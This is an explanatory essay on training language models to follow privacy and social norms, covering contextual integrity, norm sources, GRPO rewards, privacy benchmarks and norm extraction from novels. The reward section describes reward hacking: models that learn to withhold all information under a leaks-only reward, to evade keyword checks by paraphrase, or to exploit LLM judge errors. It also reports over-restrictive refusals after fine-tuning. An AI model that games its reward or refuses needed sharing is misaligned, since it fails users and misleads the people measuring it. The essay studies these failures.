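# Training language models to follow social and privacy norms, and how models can game the reward

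## What a social norm is and how a model is trained on one

A social norm is a group's shared expectation about what someone in a given role should or should not do in given circumstances. Language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI assistants, now write emails, fill in forms and make bookings for people, and these tasks often involve passing information about one person to another. Researchers have therefore begun to train models on the norms that govern such exchanges. They collect norms from a source such as statutes, survey answers or novels, turn them into training material, and adjust the model until its answers fit the norms. But a model's answers can also fit because it has learned a simpler habit that usually produces the same answers as the norm. The difference shows only in cases where the habit and the norm lead to different answers.

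*Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (Lan, Inan and colleagues, 2025) introduces the problem with an assistant that has to book a treatment appointment. The assistant can see the user's name, preferred treatment and doctor's referral, all of which the clinic needs. It can also see the full details of the user's insurance coverage, which the clinic does not need to make the booking. An engineer could hide the insurance file, but Lan and colleagues point out that in practice the information a task needs is often too entangled with the information it doesn't need to separate them. When an assistant searches a user's files, it gets back whatever is relevant to the search, regardless of who may see it. The model therefore has to work out what may go into the message.

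### The parts of a norm

In the clinic case, whoever books for the patient ought not to share more of the file than the booking requires, a rule few people would bother to write down. *Norms in the Logic of Reasons for Action in Joseph Raz* (Okami, 2020) describes how Raz, a legal philosopher, divided a mandatory norm into four elements: the "ought", the person it binds, the act, and the condition under which the person must do it. Together they form the statement "under condition c, x ought to do q". In the clinic case, the "ought" is an "ought not", the person bound is whoever acts for the patient, the act is passing on the insurance details, and the condition is that the clinic can make the booking without them.

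Raz borrowed these terms from the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright, who lists six components in the Gifford Archives' *The Analysis of Norms*. Raz's scheme leaves out two of them, the authority who issues the norm and the occasion for which it holds. Their absence suits social norms, which mostly have no issuer. The condition is the easiest part to lose. Von Wright's example is an order to shut a certain window if it starts raining. Nobody could infer the condition from the act of shutting the window, so the order has to include it. A model that has learned "never mention insurance" has also lost the condition, and will fail users who want help with a claim.

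*Reinforcing privacy reasoning in LLMs via normative simulacra from fiction* (Franchi, Choksi and colleagues, 2026) trains models on norms from ten novels. It stores each norm in this four-part form, (d, s, a, c), and adds a label for the norm's force: obligatory, prohibited, permitted, recommended or discouraged. The last two labels go beyond von Wright's definition, which does not count advice or recommendations as norms. The looser scheme seems better for manners, where people disapprove of many things they would not forbid.

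The four-part form leaves out part of Raz's account. In Raz (1999), *Practical Reason and Norms*, a rule is both a reason to do the required act and a reason to set aside some of the considerations against it. Okami illustrates this with a no-smoking rule. That nobody else is around is a fair argument for smoking, but a person who accepts the rule does not act on it. An assistant might likewise reckon that sending the insurance details now would save the clinic a phone call. If it weighs that convenience against the norm each time, it is not treating the norm as a norm, even if it can state it perfectly.

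People also use the word "norm" in a weaker sense, for whatever the members of a group regularly do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) separates the two uses with the example of brushing one's teeth in the morning, a collective habit that does not depend on whether one expects others to do the same. Following a norm does depend on expectations. In the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, which the entry summarises, people prefer to conform when they believe both that others will conform and that others think they ought to.

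A norm can be in force even when few people visibly follow it. The same entry cites Colin Turnbull's 1972 study of the Ik, among whom starving hunters went out alone to avoid having to share their prey. An observer would have counted few acts of sharing, yet the duty to share explains why they hunted alone. Common behaviour is still useful evidence of a norm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition*, norms typically show up as common behaviour that social sanctions keep in place. The sanctions are the more telling evidence, because people don't punish each other for breaking a common habit such as brushing their teeth.

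The choice between the two readings affects what a model learns to do. Franchi and colleagues treat norms as prescriptions and contrast their approach with NormBank, an earlier collection that models norms as observed patterns of behaviour. If most receptionists forward a patient's whole file out of haste, a model that learns from the pattern will do the same, while one that learns from the prescription should not.

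### Contextual integrity

Work on privacy norms in language models relies heavily on Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity. Nissenbaum also co-wrote the study on novels. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information, and a flow is appropriate when it conforms to the norms of its social context. A context is a sphere of life, such as healthcare or education, with its own roles, activities and purposes. Clients expect a lawyer to share educational credentials, and building owners expect tenants to describe their finances. Neither flow violates anyone's privacy. But if someone freely tells a friend about their troubled marriage, the friend breaks a norm by repeating the details.

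Five parameters describe a flow: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person whom the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle, meaning the terms on which the information may pass. Benthall and Cummings (2024), in *Integrating Differential Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, write them as a tuple (s, r, u, a, t), and Franchi and colleagues use the same notation. Three flows that the assistant could set off look like this:

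| Parameter | Referral to the clinic | Insurance details to the clinic | Referral to an employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | Patient, through the assistant | Patient, through the assistant | Patient, through the assistant |
| Recipient | Clinic | Clinic | Patient's manager |
| Subject | Patient | Patient | Patient |
| Type of information | Doctor's referral | Full insurance coverage | Doctor's referral |
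| Transmission principle | In confidence, to book treatment | In confidence, to book treatment | Without the patient's consent |
| Judgement | Appropriate | Inappropriate | Inappropriate |

The referral appears twice and gets opposite judgements, so labelling the document "sensitive" would not be enough to determine the right judgement. Nissenbaum rejects accounts that rest on a single factor, such as the sensitivity of the data or the subject's control over it. A description also has to include all the parameters. In large survey experiments, Nissenbaum and Kirsten Martin found that when a description omits some of them, different people interpret it differently.

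The transmission principle is the least familiar of the five. Consent is the usual example, and Nissenbaum lists many others, including "in confidence", "with notice", "required by law" and "reciprocal". A video camera in a public square changes a transmission principle even though anyone could already see the passers-by, because the people on film can no longer see who is watching them. Whether the purpose of a flow counts as a transmission principle is less settled. Lan and colleagues treat it as one, as do Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025) in *Position*, which gives the example of a patient who shares medical data with a doctor "for a medical check up". Nissenbaum reports growing sympathy for a proposal to add use as a separate parameter.

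In *Interactive Glossary*, Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider name three possible outcomes of comparing a flow with the norms: conformance, breach and lacuna. A lacuna means that no existing norm covers the flow, as may well happen when software starts to do a receptionist's work. After a breach or a lacuna, the analyst evaluates the flow by weighing the interests of the people affected, wider moral and political values, and the purposes of the context. In healthcare, much of the argument for confidentiality rests on those purposes. Patients who fear that their records will reach the wrong people may lie to their doctors or stay away, which harms other people's health as well as their own. The same purposes can also count against the patient's wishes, for instance when a doctor reports an infectious disease to public health officials. Nissenbaum starts from a presumption in favour of established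 norms, but she accepts that some are established only because they suit the powerful, and the evaluation is supposed to identify those.

The booking example slightly oversimplifies contextual integrity. Lan and colleagues count the insurance details as inappropriate because the task does not need them. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu object to several earlier systems that reason this way, because limiting disclosure to what a task requires is a different idea of privacy, which contextual integrity does not imply. A clinic that bills insurers directly may be entitled to ask for coverage details at booking, and the norm of that setting would then permit the flow. Lan and colleagues accept that norms vary, change and are hard to encode completely, and argue that a model which respects them in part is still more trustworthy than one that does not. That is a fair defence of the method, but their training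 data still treat "unnecessary" as "inappropriate", so a model trained on them can only learn to distinguish necessary details from unnecessary ones.

### Imitation, reward and the ways around it

A language model produces text by repeatedly choosing a likely next word or piece of a word, and training changes the numerical weights that determine what is likely. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the trainer gives an existing model pairs of inputs and example answers, and training makes those answers more probable. For the clinic, the input would be the user's file and request, and the answer would be a good message to the clinic, perhaps with the reasoning behind it. The model learns to imitate whatever the examples have in common, including their layout and tone as well as the judgement behind them.

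Reinforcement learning doesn't need example answers. The model writes its own attempts, a reward function scores each one, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The reward function can be an ordinary program. Lan and colleagues give each training case a list of required items and a list of restricted ones. Their program searches the model's message for keywords from both lists, then subtracts the share of restricted items present from the share of required items present. A message that contains every item the clinic needs and no restricted ones scores 1.

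Both Lan and colleagues and Franchi and colleagues use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for mathematical reasoning. The model writes a group of answers to one prompt, and each answer's reward r_i becomes an advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here mean(r) is the average reward in the group and std(r) is the standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less so. A cap limits the size of each update, and a penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from where it started. Because each answer is compared with the group's average, the trainer does not need a second network to estimate the expected reward. If all the answers earn the same reward, every numerator is zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

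Suppose the model writes four messages, and the assistant's file holds two restricted items: the insurance details and an old diagnosis irrelevant to the treatment. The table gives the rewards and advantages under the rule just described and under a cruder rule that only subtracts for restricted items.

| Message to the clinic | Reward | Advantage | Reward, leaks only | Advantage, leaks only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
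| Everything needed, nothing else | 1 | +1.51 | 0 | +0.90 |
| Everything needed and one restricted item | 0.5 | +0.30 | −0.5 | −0.30 |
| No information at all | 0 | −0.90 | 0 | +0.90 |
| The whole file | 0 | −0.90 | −1 | −1.51 |

Under the full rule the mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation about 0.415, so the well-judged message gets (1 − 0.375) / 0.415, or about 1.51. The message with one leak still scores slightly above the mean, because the group is poor. Under the leaks-only rule the useless message earns as much as the well-judged one, and it is far easier to produce because it takes no judgement about which items to share.

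Refusing to share anything is thus a normative proxy, meaning an easily produced feature that tends to accompany norm-following and can earn reward in its place. Silence accompanies norm-following because discreet people often say little. But Nissenbaum's theory does not treat stopping a flow of information as the right default, so an assistant that withholds the referral fails the patient without protecting any norm. A model can also learn a proxy through imitation. Franchi and colleagues found that after SFT alone, most of their models leaked less but also refused when they should have answered. They describe the change as a general bias towards restricting information, regardless of context.

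Reward hacking is when a model scores well without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. The term does not imply that the model intends to do this, because training reinforces whatever scores well. Even the fuller of the two rules above allows it. The program looks for keywords, so a message that describes the old diagnosis in other words counts as not revealing it, and a bare list of the required items counts as a booking request.

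Keyword rules cannot check whether reasoning makes sense, so trainers often use an LLM judge, a second language model that scores the answer against written criteria. Franchi and colleagues use one to check whether the norms a model invokes match norms from the source text. A judge can recognise a paraphrase that a keyword search would miss. But judges also make mistakes, and the same researchers observe that the judges in their evaluations do so more often than human experts in the field. When a judge supplies the reward, training will reinforce any of its mistakes that raise the score.

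### The five benchmarks

Researchers check whether training has worked by running the model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test cases with a scoring rule. Franchi and colleagues use five benchmarks, and the differences between these tests matter because a proxy that scores well on one may fail on another.

GoldCoin-HIPAA consists of 214 legal cases, half of which involve the privacy rule under HIPAA, the American health insurance act of 1996. The model has to decide whether the rule applies to a case and then whether the conduct complied with it.

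*PrivacyLens* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2024) tests both how a model answers questions about privacy and how it acts. It uses 493 situations in which passing on some piece of information would break a norm. The model first answers questions about whether sharing the information would be acceptable. It then acts as an assistant that has already gathered the information from a calendar or inbox, and writes the final email or message. In one case, John wants help with an email to his manager, and his calendar shows that he is talking to other companies about a new job. GPT-4, a leading model at the time, did well on the questions but leaked information in about 26% of the final actions, even when instructed to protect privacy. The correct answer to every question is "no", so a model that objects to everything would get full marks on the questions.

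ConfAIde has 108 questions about when to disclose information and when to withhold it. For some of them, crowdworkers recorded their own privacy expectations, and the score is the correlation between the model's ratings and theirs.

In VLM-GeoPrivacy, the model is given a photograph of a public scene and must say where it was taken, but only as precisely as the picture's context warrants. Of the original 1,200 images, 783 are still available. A model may score poorly even if it picked up on the context. On the same kind of task, *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) could recover the appropriate level of detail from a model's internal activations before it answered, even when the answer disclosed too much or too little.

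The CI-RL vignettes are 729 synthetic cases that Lan and colleagues generated for their own training and testing. In each case, the model has to complete a task for a user, and the required and restricted information is mixed together and unlabelled. Before training, the smallest model they tried, with 1.5 billion parameters, left out everything restricted 37.5% of the time, included everything required 35.9% of the time, and did both 4.7% of the time.

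## Choosing a source of norms

An assistant that books a clinic appointment needs a norm about what information to pass on. Its developer can draw on several sources, which supply different parts of that norm. Annotators can write it down from experience, or the developer can look it up in a health privacy law. A language model can generate examples of bookings that go well or badly, and a novel can show how people in some society keep or betray a confidence.

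| Source | What it supplies | What it leaves out | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdsourced rules | Everyday judgements on a very wide range of behaviour | Often the conditions, and what happens to people who break the rule | Training and paying annotators |
| Statutes | Explicit permissions and prohibitions, with exceptions | Expectations that no law covers | Finding court cases to learn from |
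| Synthetic vignettes | Cases for any setting, in which sharing is sometimes right and sometimes wrong | The untidy detail of real situations | Little per case, but people have to check them |
| Fiction | Norms together with roles, breaches and consequences | Present-day institutions | Computing time for extraction |

### Rules from crowdworkers

In *Social Chemistry 101*, Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) collected 104,000 one-sentence situations from two Reddit forums, the advice column Dear Abby and a corpus of short everyday stories. They asked crowdworkers to write one to five "rules of thumb" for each situation, as if teaching a five-year-old how to behave. The workers produced 292,000 rules, including one that says it is rude to run a blender at 5am. Workers then labelled the rules with attributes, including how many people would agree and how much cultural pressure surrounds the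 action.

The format allows conflicting norms. For punching a friend who stole from you, one rule condemns injuring people and another accepts the wish for revenge. But many of the Reddit situations have only a few rules, and *Towards Explaining Subjective Ground of Individuals on Social Media* (2022) reports that most of these situations have rules supporting only one side. The paper had to create rules for the other side by reversing the judgement words.

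The rules also tend to leave out the conditions under which they apply. Forbes and colleagues told workers to write rules that would hold beyond the specific situation, which makes the rules reusable but removes details that could decide a case. The researchers point out that calling the police on a neighbour may be worse if the neighbour is African American, because of racial profiling, but the rule "it is expected that you report crimes" doesn't mention race.

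Moral Stories, published by Denis Emelin and colleagues in 2021, restores some context to rules from Social Chemistry 101 by building 12,000 short narratives around them. Each narrative has a norm, a situation, a person with a goal, and two actions, one that follows the norm and one that breaks it, each with a consequence. A model can compare two ways of reaching the same goal. But each story shows its norm in a situation where it applies, so a model learns little about when the norm doesn't apply.

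*NormBank* (Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) addresses that limit. Annotators were given a setting and a behaviour, and described the circumstances in which the behaviour would be expected, okay or unexpected. For example, people expect a customer in a café to drink coffee, but they don't expect a working barista to. The resulting 155,000 norms have an average of 2.6 conditions each, such as a person's role or the time of day. Simple rules can fail when conditions combine. It is typically fine to drink soda while working, and fine for a waiter to drink soda, but a waiter who is working should not.

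This detail was expensive to collect. The researchers wrote 75 to 200 words of feedback on each of 2,502 practice tasks, and annotators earned a median of $30 an hour. Even so, when other people checked a sample, a majority judged only 55% of the situations fully correct. The labels are also a problem for teaching norms, because "expected" covers both what duty requires and what people will very probably do. Ziems and colleagues chose this neutral wording deliberately, and they tell users not to take NormBank as advice.

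### Statutes

A statute contains explicit norms, usually with the conditions under which they apply. In *GoldCoin*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2024) turned the HIPAA privacy rule into training cases. They arranged the text as a tree of sections and subsections, and treated each path from the top down to a single clause as one norm. GPT-4 sorted the norms into 269 permissions and 40 prohibitions, then wrote a short story for each one that included the sender, recipient and other parameters of an information flow. Filters removed stories that lacked a parameter or matched a different clause. Two experts reviewed the 309 remaining cases and found the verdict correct in 99% of them.

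When Fan and colleagues trained four models on the text of the statute alone, three of them became worse at judging whether conduct in real court cases complied with HIPAA. Training on the stories improved all four. Their macro F1, a score that gives permitted and prohibited cases equal weight, rose from 41–57 to 59–67.

It is less clear that the models had learned the rule. Of the 107 HIPAA court cases in the test, 87 describe permitted conduct, so a model that always answered "permitted" would be right 81% of the time. None of the four trained models reached that accuracy, although they beat such a model on macro F1 because they caught some of the violations. Fan and colleagues also checked which clause each model cited. The model with the most accurate citations named the right clause in 53% of cases and gave the right verdict in 77%, so in at least 23% of cases it gave the right verdict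 but cited the wrong clause.

The same research group also tried supplying the law without training the model. *Privacy Checklist* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2024) retrieves relevant HIPAA clauses and shows them to the model along with the case. HIPAA uses terms like "covered entities" where court cases mention surgeons, so the researchers built a graph that links everyday roles to legal terms. They also recorded 761 cross-references, which GoldCoin's cases leave out, because one clause often depends on others. For instance, a clause that permits disclosure with the patient's authorization applies only if the authorization is valid under a second section and a third does not prohibit the disclosure. On real cases, retrieving clauses by matching words gave an average accuracy of 80% across six models, compared with 73% for step-by-step prompting based on contextual integrity.

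Models still had trouble recognising violations. With Meta's Llama 3, the average F1 was 77 on permitted cases and 46 on prohibited ones. Li and colleagues found that models tended to assume a clause's conditions had been met when the case did not mention them, so a statute's careful conditions do little to help such models.

### From regulations to rewards

In *Context Reasoner*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2025) added reinforcement learning to the legal approach and extended it to three laws: HIPAA, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the EU AI Act. They started with 6,348 cases with known verdicts and kept a fifth for testing. They turned each case into a multiple-choice question about whether the law prohibits the event, permits it or doesn't apply to it.

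They put the training questions to DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, and kept the answers that passed an automatic check. Each answer contains a chain of reasoning, a list of the information flow's parameters and a verdict. In one example, a property company has collected personal data without a legal basis and failed to delete it promptly on request. The reasoning covers the relevant GDPR articles and ends with the verdict "prohibited". They first trained a smaller model, OpenThinker-7B, to imitate 5,080 such answers through SFT. They then trained it on the same questions with reinforcement learning, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older relative of GRPO. The reward was 1 for the correct verdict and 0 otherwise. Producing the example answers cost only about $100, though training and testing needed eight high-end graphics processors.

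The table gives the percentage of test cases each model judged correctly. OpenThinker-7B is a version of Qwen2.5-7B with extra training, mostly in mathematics and programming.

| Model | GDPR | HIPAA | EU AI Act | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.05 | 76.74 | 47.16 | 70.65 |
| OpenThinker-7B | 87.26 | 81.39 | 70.50 | 79.71 |
| After imitation of legal reasoning | 91.71 | 86.04 | 84.33 | 87.36 |
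| After reinforcement learning | 92.19 | 88.37 | 84.33 | 88.29 |

Hu and colleagues report an improvement of 17.64 points, which is the difference between the first and last rows. About half of that improvement was present before any legal training. Imitation added 7.65 points and reinforcement learning added 0.93. Most of the gain from reinforcement learning comes from HIPAA, where the percentages are consistent with a test set of 43 cases, so the rise would be one more correct answer. When the researchers trained six other models the same way, reinforcement learning lowered the average for three of them. It helped OpenThinker more at identifying the sender, recipient, subject and type of information in a case, raising its score from 71.75% to 75.33%.

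The GDPR column also needs some caution because about 78% of its cases are violations, so a model could score 78% by always answering "prohibited". The AI Act cases divide almost evenly among the three answers, so the rise from 70.50% to 84.33% is better evidence of learning. But the reward still depends only on the verdict, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a correct answer with sound reasoning.

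Franchi and colleagues later ran the finished model on their own benchmarks. It scored a macro F1 of 96 on whether HIPAA applied to a case, but only 57 on whether the conduct complied. The low compliance score is surprising because the case counts suggest that the model had trained on most of the same court cases. When it acted as an assistant in PrivacyLens, only 34.5% of its responses were helpful, and 31% of the helpful ones leaked something. The comparison is rough because the two teams prompt and score models differently. Still, these results give no sign that training a model to classify legal cases teaches it to be discreet when writing emails.

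### Invented cases and novels

Researchers invent court cases partly because real ones are scarce. GoldCoin ties each invented case to a clause, whereas in other sets, such as the one Lan and colleagues generated, the model that writes the case also decides what is appropriate. The main advantage of inventing cases is control over what they test. *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* draws its scenarios from the theory's categories and scores a system both for withholding information when the norms forbid sharing and for sharing it when they permit it, so a system earns nothing by staying silent when sharing is permitted.

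Invented cases are often too easy, however. With the same retrieval method, the models that Li and colleagues tested averaged 91% on GoldCoin's synthetic cases and 80% on the real ones. The researchers found that the model that wrote the synthetic cases had simplified the context into unrealistic stories with obvious answers. Franchi and colleagues make a related complaint about privacy benchmarks whose vignettes call information "sensitive" or "confidential" without stating the conditions under which it may be shared. A model can judge such a case correctly just by reacting to the label.

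Franchi and colleagues used novels because vignettes lack their complexity. Characters in a novel have to deal with several expectations at once, and people who break a norm usually suffer for it, so the text contains sanctions as well as behaviour. The books came from Project Gutenberg, a free library of about 75,000 books, and a language model extracted the norms and information flows without human annotators. But novels contain much more about conduct in general than about information. The ten books yielded 11,498 norms and only 1,241 information flows, and about 87% of the passages contained no flow.

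Teaching values through stories is an older idea. In 2016 Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison proposed that an agent could learn acceptable behaviour from simple stories that crowdworkers write about everyday activities. An agent sent to fetch a prescription might find that stealing the medicine is fastest. Riedl and Harrison therefore rewarded the agent for following the sequence of events in the stories, which includes waiting in line and paying. In 2020 Md Sultan Al Nahian and colleagues trained classifiers on *Goofus and Gallant*, a children's comic strip in which one boy behaves badly and the other well, and found that the classifiers could also tell good behaviour from bad in other kinds of stories.

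The 2026 work uses novels that were not written to teach norms, and it trains a language model to state its reasons. It replaces the single label of good or bad behaviour with norms in Raz's four-part form, and the reward depends on the norms of the society in the book.

### Stand-ins for norms

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu think that most of this research has the wrong target. They examined nine works that apply contextual integrity to language models, among them GoldCoin, Privacy Checklist, PrivacyLens and ConfAIde, and concluded that all nine judge information flows against a substitute for the context's norms. They object to substituting law because law and norms diverge. Photographing a stranger on a train, for example, may be legal and still violate that person's privacy. They object to substituting crowdworkers' preferences because a norm can serve the common good against the wishes of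 some individuals, as with the duty to report certain diseases. One of the nine studies relied on eight annotators, and in another some of the authors made the judgements themselves. Other works count leaks of "private" items such as names and locations, which ignores who receives them and why. None of the nine takes the theory's last step of assessing whether a norm is legitimate.

Lan and colleagues' defence of partial compliance is partly persuasive, because HIPAA agrees with much of what patients expect of a clinic, so a model that follows it will often do the right thing. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu accept that the earlier work is useful, for instance for checking legal compliance, as long as researchers don't present the result as privacy in Nissenbaum's sense. They propose instead that experts, officials and industry deliberate about norms. That might settle some hard cases, but it seems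 unlikely to produce thousands of training examples.

A partly right source of norms can make a model worse if its errors are consistent, because training teaches the model the same errors. Franchi and colleagues describe a PrivacyLens case about someone in an address confidentiality programme, which gives people at risk a substitute address that is safe to share. The untrained model gave the substitute address but also revealed that the person was in the programme. Two trained versions gave only the address. The benchmark's LLM judge passed the first response and marked the other two as leaks, apparently because it treated any address as sensitive. A model trained on this judge's verdicts would be worse than one with no privacy training, though a single case cannot show how often this happens.

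The objection also applies to novels. Unlike most vignettes, they depict a social context in the theory's full sense, with roles and purposes. But the norms in a novel are one novelist's picture of a society, and real institutions such as clinics don't operate by them. The evaluation also depends on the substitutes that Shvartzshnaider and Duddu criticise, since three of the five benchmarks are among the nine works they examined.

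### Whose norms

Forbes and colleagues restricted their collection to the English-speaking cultures of North America, and all of NormBank's annotators lived in the United States in 2022. Franchi and colleagues observe that some benchmarks, including PrivacyLens, centre on a handful of characters from Western, educated and wealthy societies.

A majority can also be wrong about a minority's norms within one country. One NormBank annotator, who apparently knew the Cambodian New Year, marked honouring one's ancestors as normal for Cambodians on that day, while another, who did not know the custom, marked it as unexpected. Ziems and colleagues attribute disagreements in their quality check to such differences, so some situations that failed the majority vote may accurately describe norms that most evaluators did not know. They recommend that the people affected by a norm have control over auditing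 it.

Some recent work gives the model a particular culture's norm to apply. *CRISP* (2026) trains a classifier on 16,545 examples. The classifier receives the culture, the scenario, the relevant norm and the answer, and decides whether the answer rests on that norm. *NORMCRAFT* (2026) uses an LLM judge to check whether a generated norm keeps the actor, the action and the important conditions of a reference norm. Both methods guard against vague or generic norms. But somebody has to write the reference first, and if a community disagrees with it, these methods will mark that community's own norm as an error.

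Fiction adds norms from other societies, though mostly from one period. Eight of the ten novels date from the nineteenth century and supply about 92% of the norms. All ten authors were European or American. One norm from *Pride and Prejudice* is that a young woman should time her coughs so they don't disturb others, which in the novel is a joke at her expense. Another, from *1984*, is that citizens must not switch off the screens used to watch them.

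Franchi and colleagues acknowledge that the novels may carry the class, gender and racial biases of their time, but reply that they endorse none of this content and aim to teach only the form of normative reasoning. The variety of the books gives this reply some support. The rule about the screens is correct for one novel and absurd for the other nine, so working out the norms from the passage would help a model across the whole set, but memorising that rule would not. The reply is weaker for assumptions that most of the books share, such as what a woman may say or what a servant may know, because a model could absorb those and still do well on every nineteenth-century novel. Researchers could test for this by giving a trained model the same request on behalf of a man and a woman, or an employer and a cleaner, and comparing what it discloses. None of the five benchmarks includes that comparison.

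## Extracting norms and information flows from novels

Novels seldom state the norms of the societies they depict, so readers infer them from which acts cause a scandal and which pass without comment. Franchi and colleagues had a language model do this for ten novels and record their norms and information flows in a fixed format. They call the full set of norms from one book its normative universe, and the norms and flows together normative simulacra. Because no human annotated this material, its quality depends on the extracting model and its prompts.

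### The pipeline

Qwen2.5-72B, a model from Alibaba, extracts the norms and information flows. A program first cuts each novel into chunks of 6,000 characters, or about a thousand words. Each chunk repeats the last 1,000 characters of the one before, so a short exchange at a boundary still appears whole in at least one chunk. The model processes each chunk independently.

The model finds information flows in two passes. In the first, it reasons about the scene by quoting the relevant words, explaining who is telling what to whom, naming the social setting and considering whether people in that society would accept the exchange. In the second, it turns each flow into a structured record with the five parameters of contextual integrity, a judgement (appropriate, inappropriate or ambiguous), the norms behind the judgement and a confidence score from 0 to 10. A technique called guided decoding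 lets the model produce only the expected fields and permitted values, which ensures that a record has the right form but cannot check its content. Franchi and colleagues chose Qwen2.5 over the newer Qwen3.5 because guided decoding did not yet work properly with the newer models.

The model extracts norms in three passes. In the first, it looks for five kinds of evidence: behaviour that everyone takes for granted, violations and their consequences, the narrator's comments, characters' thoughts about what is proper, and rituals such as formal introductions. For example, an elopement that disgraces a family reveals a norm about parental consent, even if no character states it. The model can propose up to ten norms per chunk in this pass. In the second, it puts each norm into Raz's four-part form, labels its force and notes whether it governs an information flow.

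The prompts for these two passes already specify social roles instead of named characters, and in the third pass the model replaces any names that remain. It receives the norm, the chunk, a summary of the book and a list of any names or plot details that an automated check has found. For example, Elizabeth Bennet, the heroine of *Pride and Prejudice*, becomes "an unmarried gentleman's daughter". Franchi and colleagues want the role to make clear why the norm applies to the person. For a norm about matchmaking, "a mother" would be too vague, so the model should write something closer to "a mother of daughters of marriageable age".

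### Why norms and flows need separate records

An information flow happens in a scene, whereas a norm is an expectation that holds whether or not anyone meets it. The prompts illustrate the difference with a scene from *Pride and Prejudice* in which the clergyman Mr Collins tells Elizabeth that he wants to marry her. He is both the sender and the subject of this flow, she is the recipient, and the transmission principle is the protocol of formal courtship. The norm is that an unmarried woman of genteel birth should receive a respectable suitor's proposal with courtesy and serious consideration. If Elizabeth laughed at him, she would break the norm, but the recorded flow would be the same.

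Recording norms separately from information flows makes it possible to check whether a flow breaches a norm, which is the point of comparing the two in Nissenbaum's theory. If the extractor produced norms by rewording flows, every flow would come with a norm that approved it, and nobody could use the norms to find a breach. Separate records also allow for norms about mourning, hospitality or debt, which have no sender or recipient.

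The extractor sometimes confused norms with information flows. One of the published flows comes from the scene in which Elizabeth hears from Lady Catherine, a rich aristocrat, of a rumour that Elizabeth will marry Lady Catherine's nephew. The extractor classified this as gossip about other people's faults and marked it inappropriate. Under "transmission principle" it entered "prohibition", with a note that people condemn gossip and slander. That is a norm, but the field should contain the terms on which Lady Catherine passed the information on. Calling the exchange gossip is also doubtful, because Lady Catherine is repeating the rumour to the person it is about. The record omits the earlier flow, in which someone else passed the gossip to Lady Catherine.

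### Telling a norm from a scheme

Franchi and colleagues consider the most common extraction error to be describing what one character did and presenting it as a norm. They included worked examples in the prompt to prevent this. In one, Jane Bennet is ill at Netherfield, the house of the wealthy bachelor Mr Bingley. Her mother is delighted, because a longer stay gives Mr Bingley more time to become attached to her. The prompt contrasts a wrong reading of the passage with a right one:

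| Part of the norm | Wrong: Mrs Bennet's scheme | Right: the social norm |
|---|---|---|
| Person bound | Mrs Bennet | A mother of genteel standing |
| Act | Hastening Jane's recovery, which she should avoid | Taking active measures to promote good matches for her unmarried daughters |
| Condition | Jane's health is not in immediate danger | The daughters are of marriageable age and suitable men are available |

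The model has to check whether each candidate norm would still hold for another person in the same role, whether the act could recur, whether the condition could arise in other families, and whether someone who had never read the novel would understand the norm. The scheme fails all four tests because it concerns one woman, one illness and one visit, and someone who hadn't read the book would not see why a mother should want her daughter to stay ill. The norm about good matches passes, since any mother of that class would face the same expectation.

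These tests mostly check how general the wording is, so a character's scheme can pass them if someone rewrites it in general terms. Franchi and colleagues give the example of a rule that mothers should make their daughters ride when rain is likely. Mrs Bennet does send Jane to Netherfield on horseback in the hope of rain, but her neighbours would not recognise this as a duty of mothers. The prompt for the second pass therefore adds a test of whether the depicted society would recognise the norm as a general expectation.

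The prompt for the third pass partly undoes this work. One of its examples starts with the norm that Mrs Bennet should promote Jane's extended stay at Netherfield. The sample answer rewrites this as an expectation that a mother of unmarried daughters will "promote extended social proximity between a daughter and an eligible suitor". The wording is general, but the content is still close to Mrs Bennet's scheme. Any scheme that survives the first two passes will come out sounding like a social norm, because at this stage the model may not discard a norm and must preserve its prescriptive content exactly.

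Many of the extractor's worked examples come from *Pride and Prejudice*, and a few come from other books in the set. These examples include answers for some of the scenes the extractor has to analyse, so its results may look better on that novel than on the rest.

### What the ten novels yielded

| Novel | Chunks | Information flows | Norms | Norms per chunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Les Misérables* | 514 | 255 | 2,864 | 5.6 |
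| *The Count of Monte Cristo* | 406 | 358 | 2,041 | 5.0 |
| *Bleak House* | 339 | 210 | 1,751 | 5.2 |
| *Middlemarch* | 312 | 128 | 1,515 | 4.9 |
| *Anna Karenina* | 255 | 58 | 1,304 | 5.1 |
| *Pride and Prejudice* | 123 | 49 | 664 | 5.4 |
| *1984* | 108 | 140 | 588 | 5.4 |
| *The Age of Innocence* | 86 | 20 | 384 | 4.5 |
| *The Picture of Dorian Gray* | 49 | 17 | 267 | 5.4 |
| *Alice in Wonderland* | 24 | 6 | 120 | 5.0 |
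| Total | 2,216 | 1,241 | 11,498 | 5.2 |

About 87% of the chunks have no information flow, so all the flows come from roughly 290 chunks, with about four in each. That seems like too few chunks, because the prompt counts gossip, letters, introductions, eavesdropping and even deliberate silence as flows, and a thousand words of Dickens or Austen almost always contain at least one of these. *Alice in Wonderland* is largely conversation, yet the model found only six flows in it, five of them in legal settings such as the trial.

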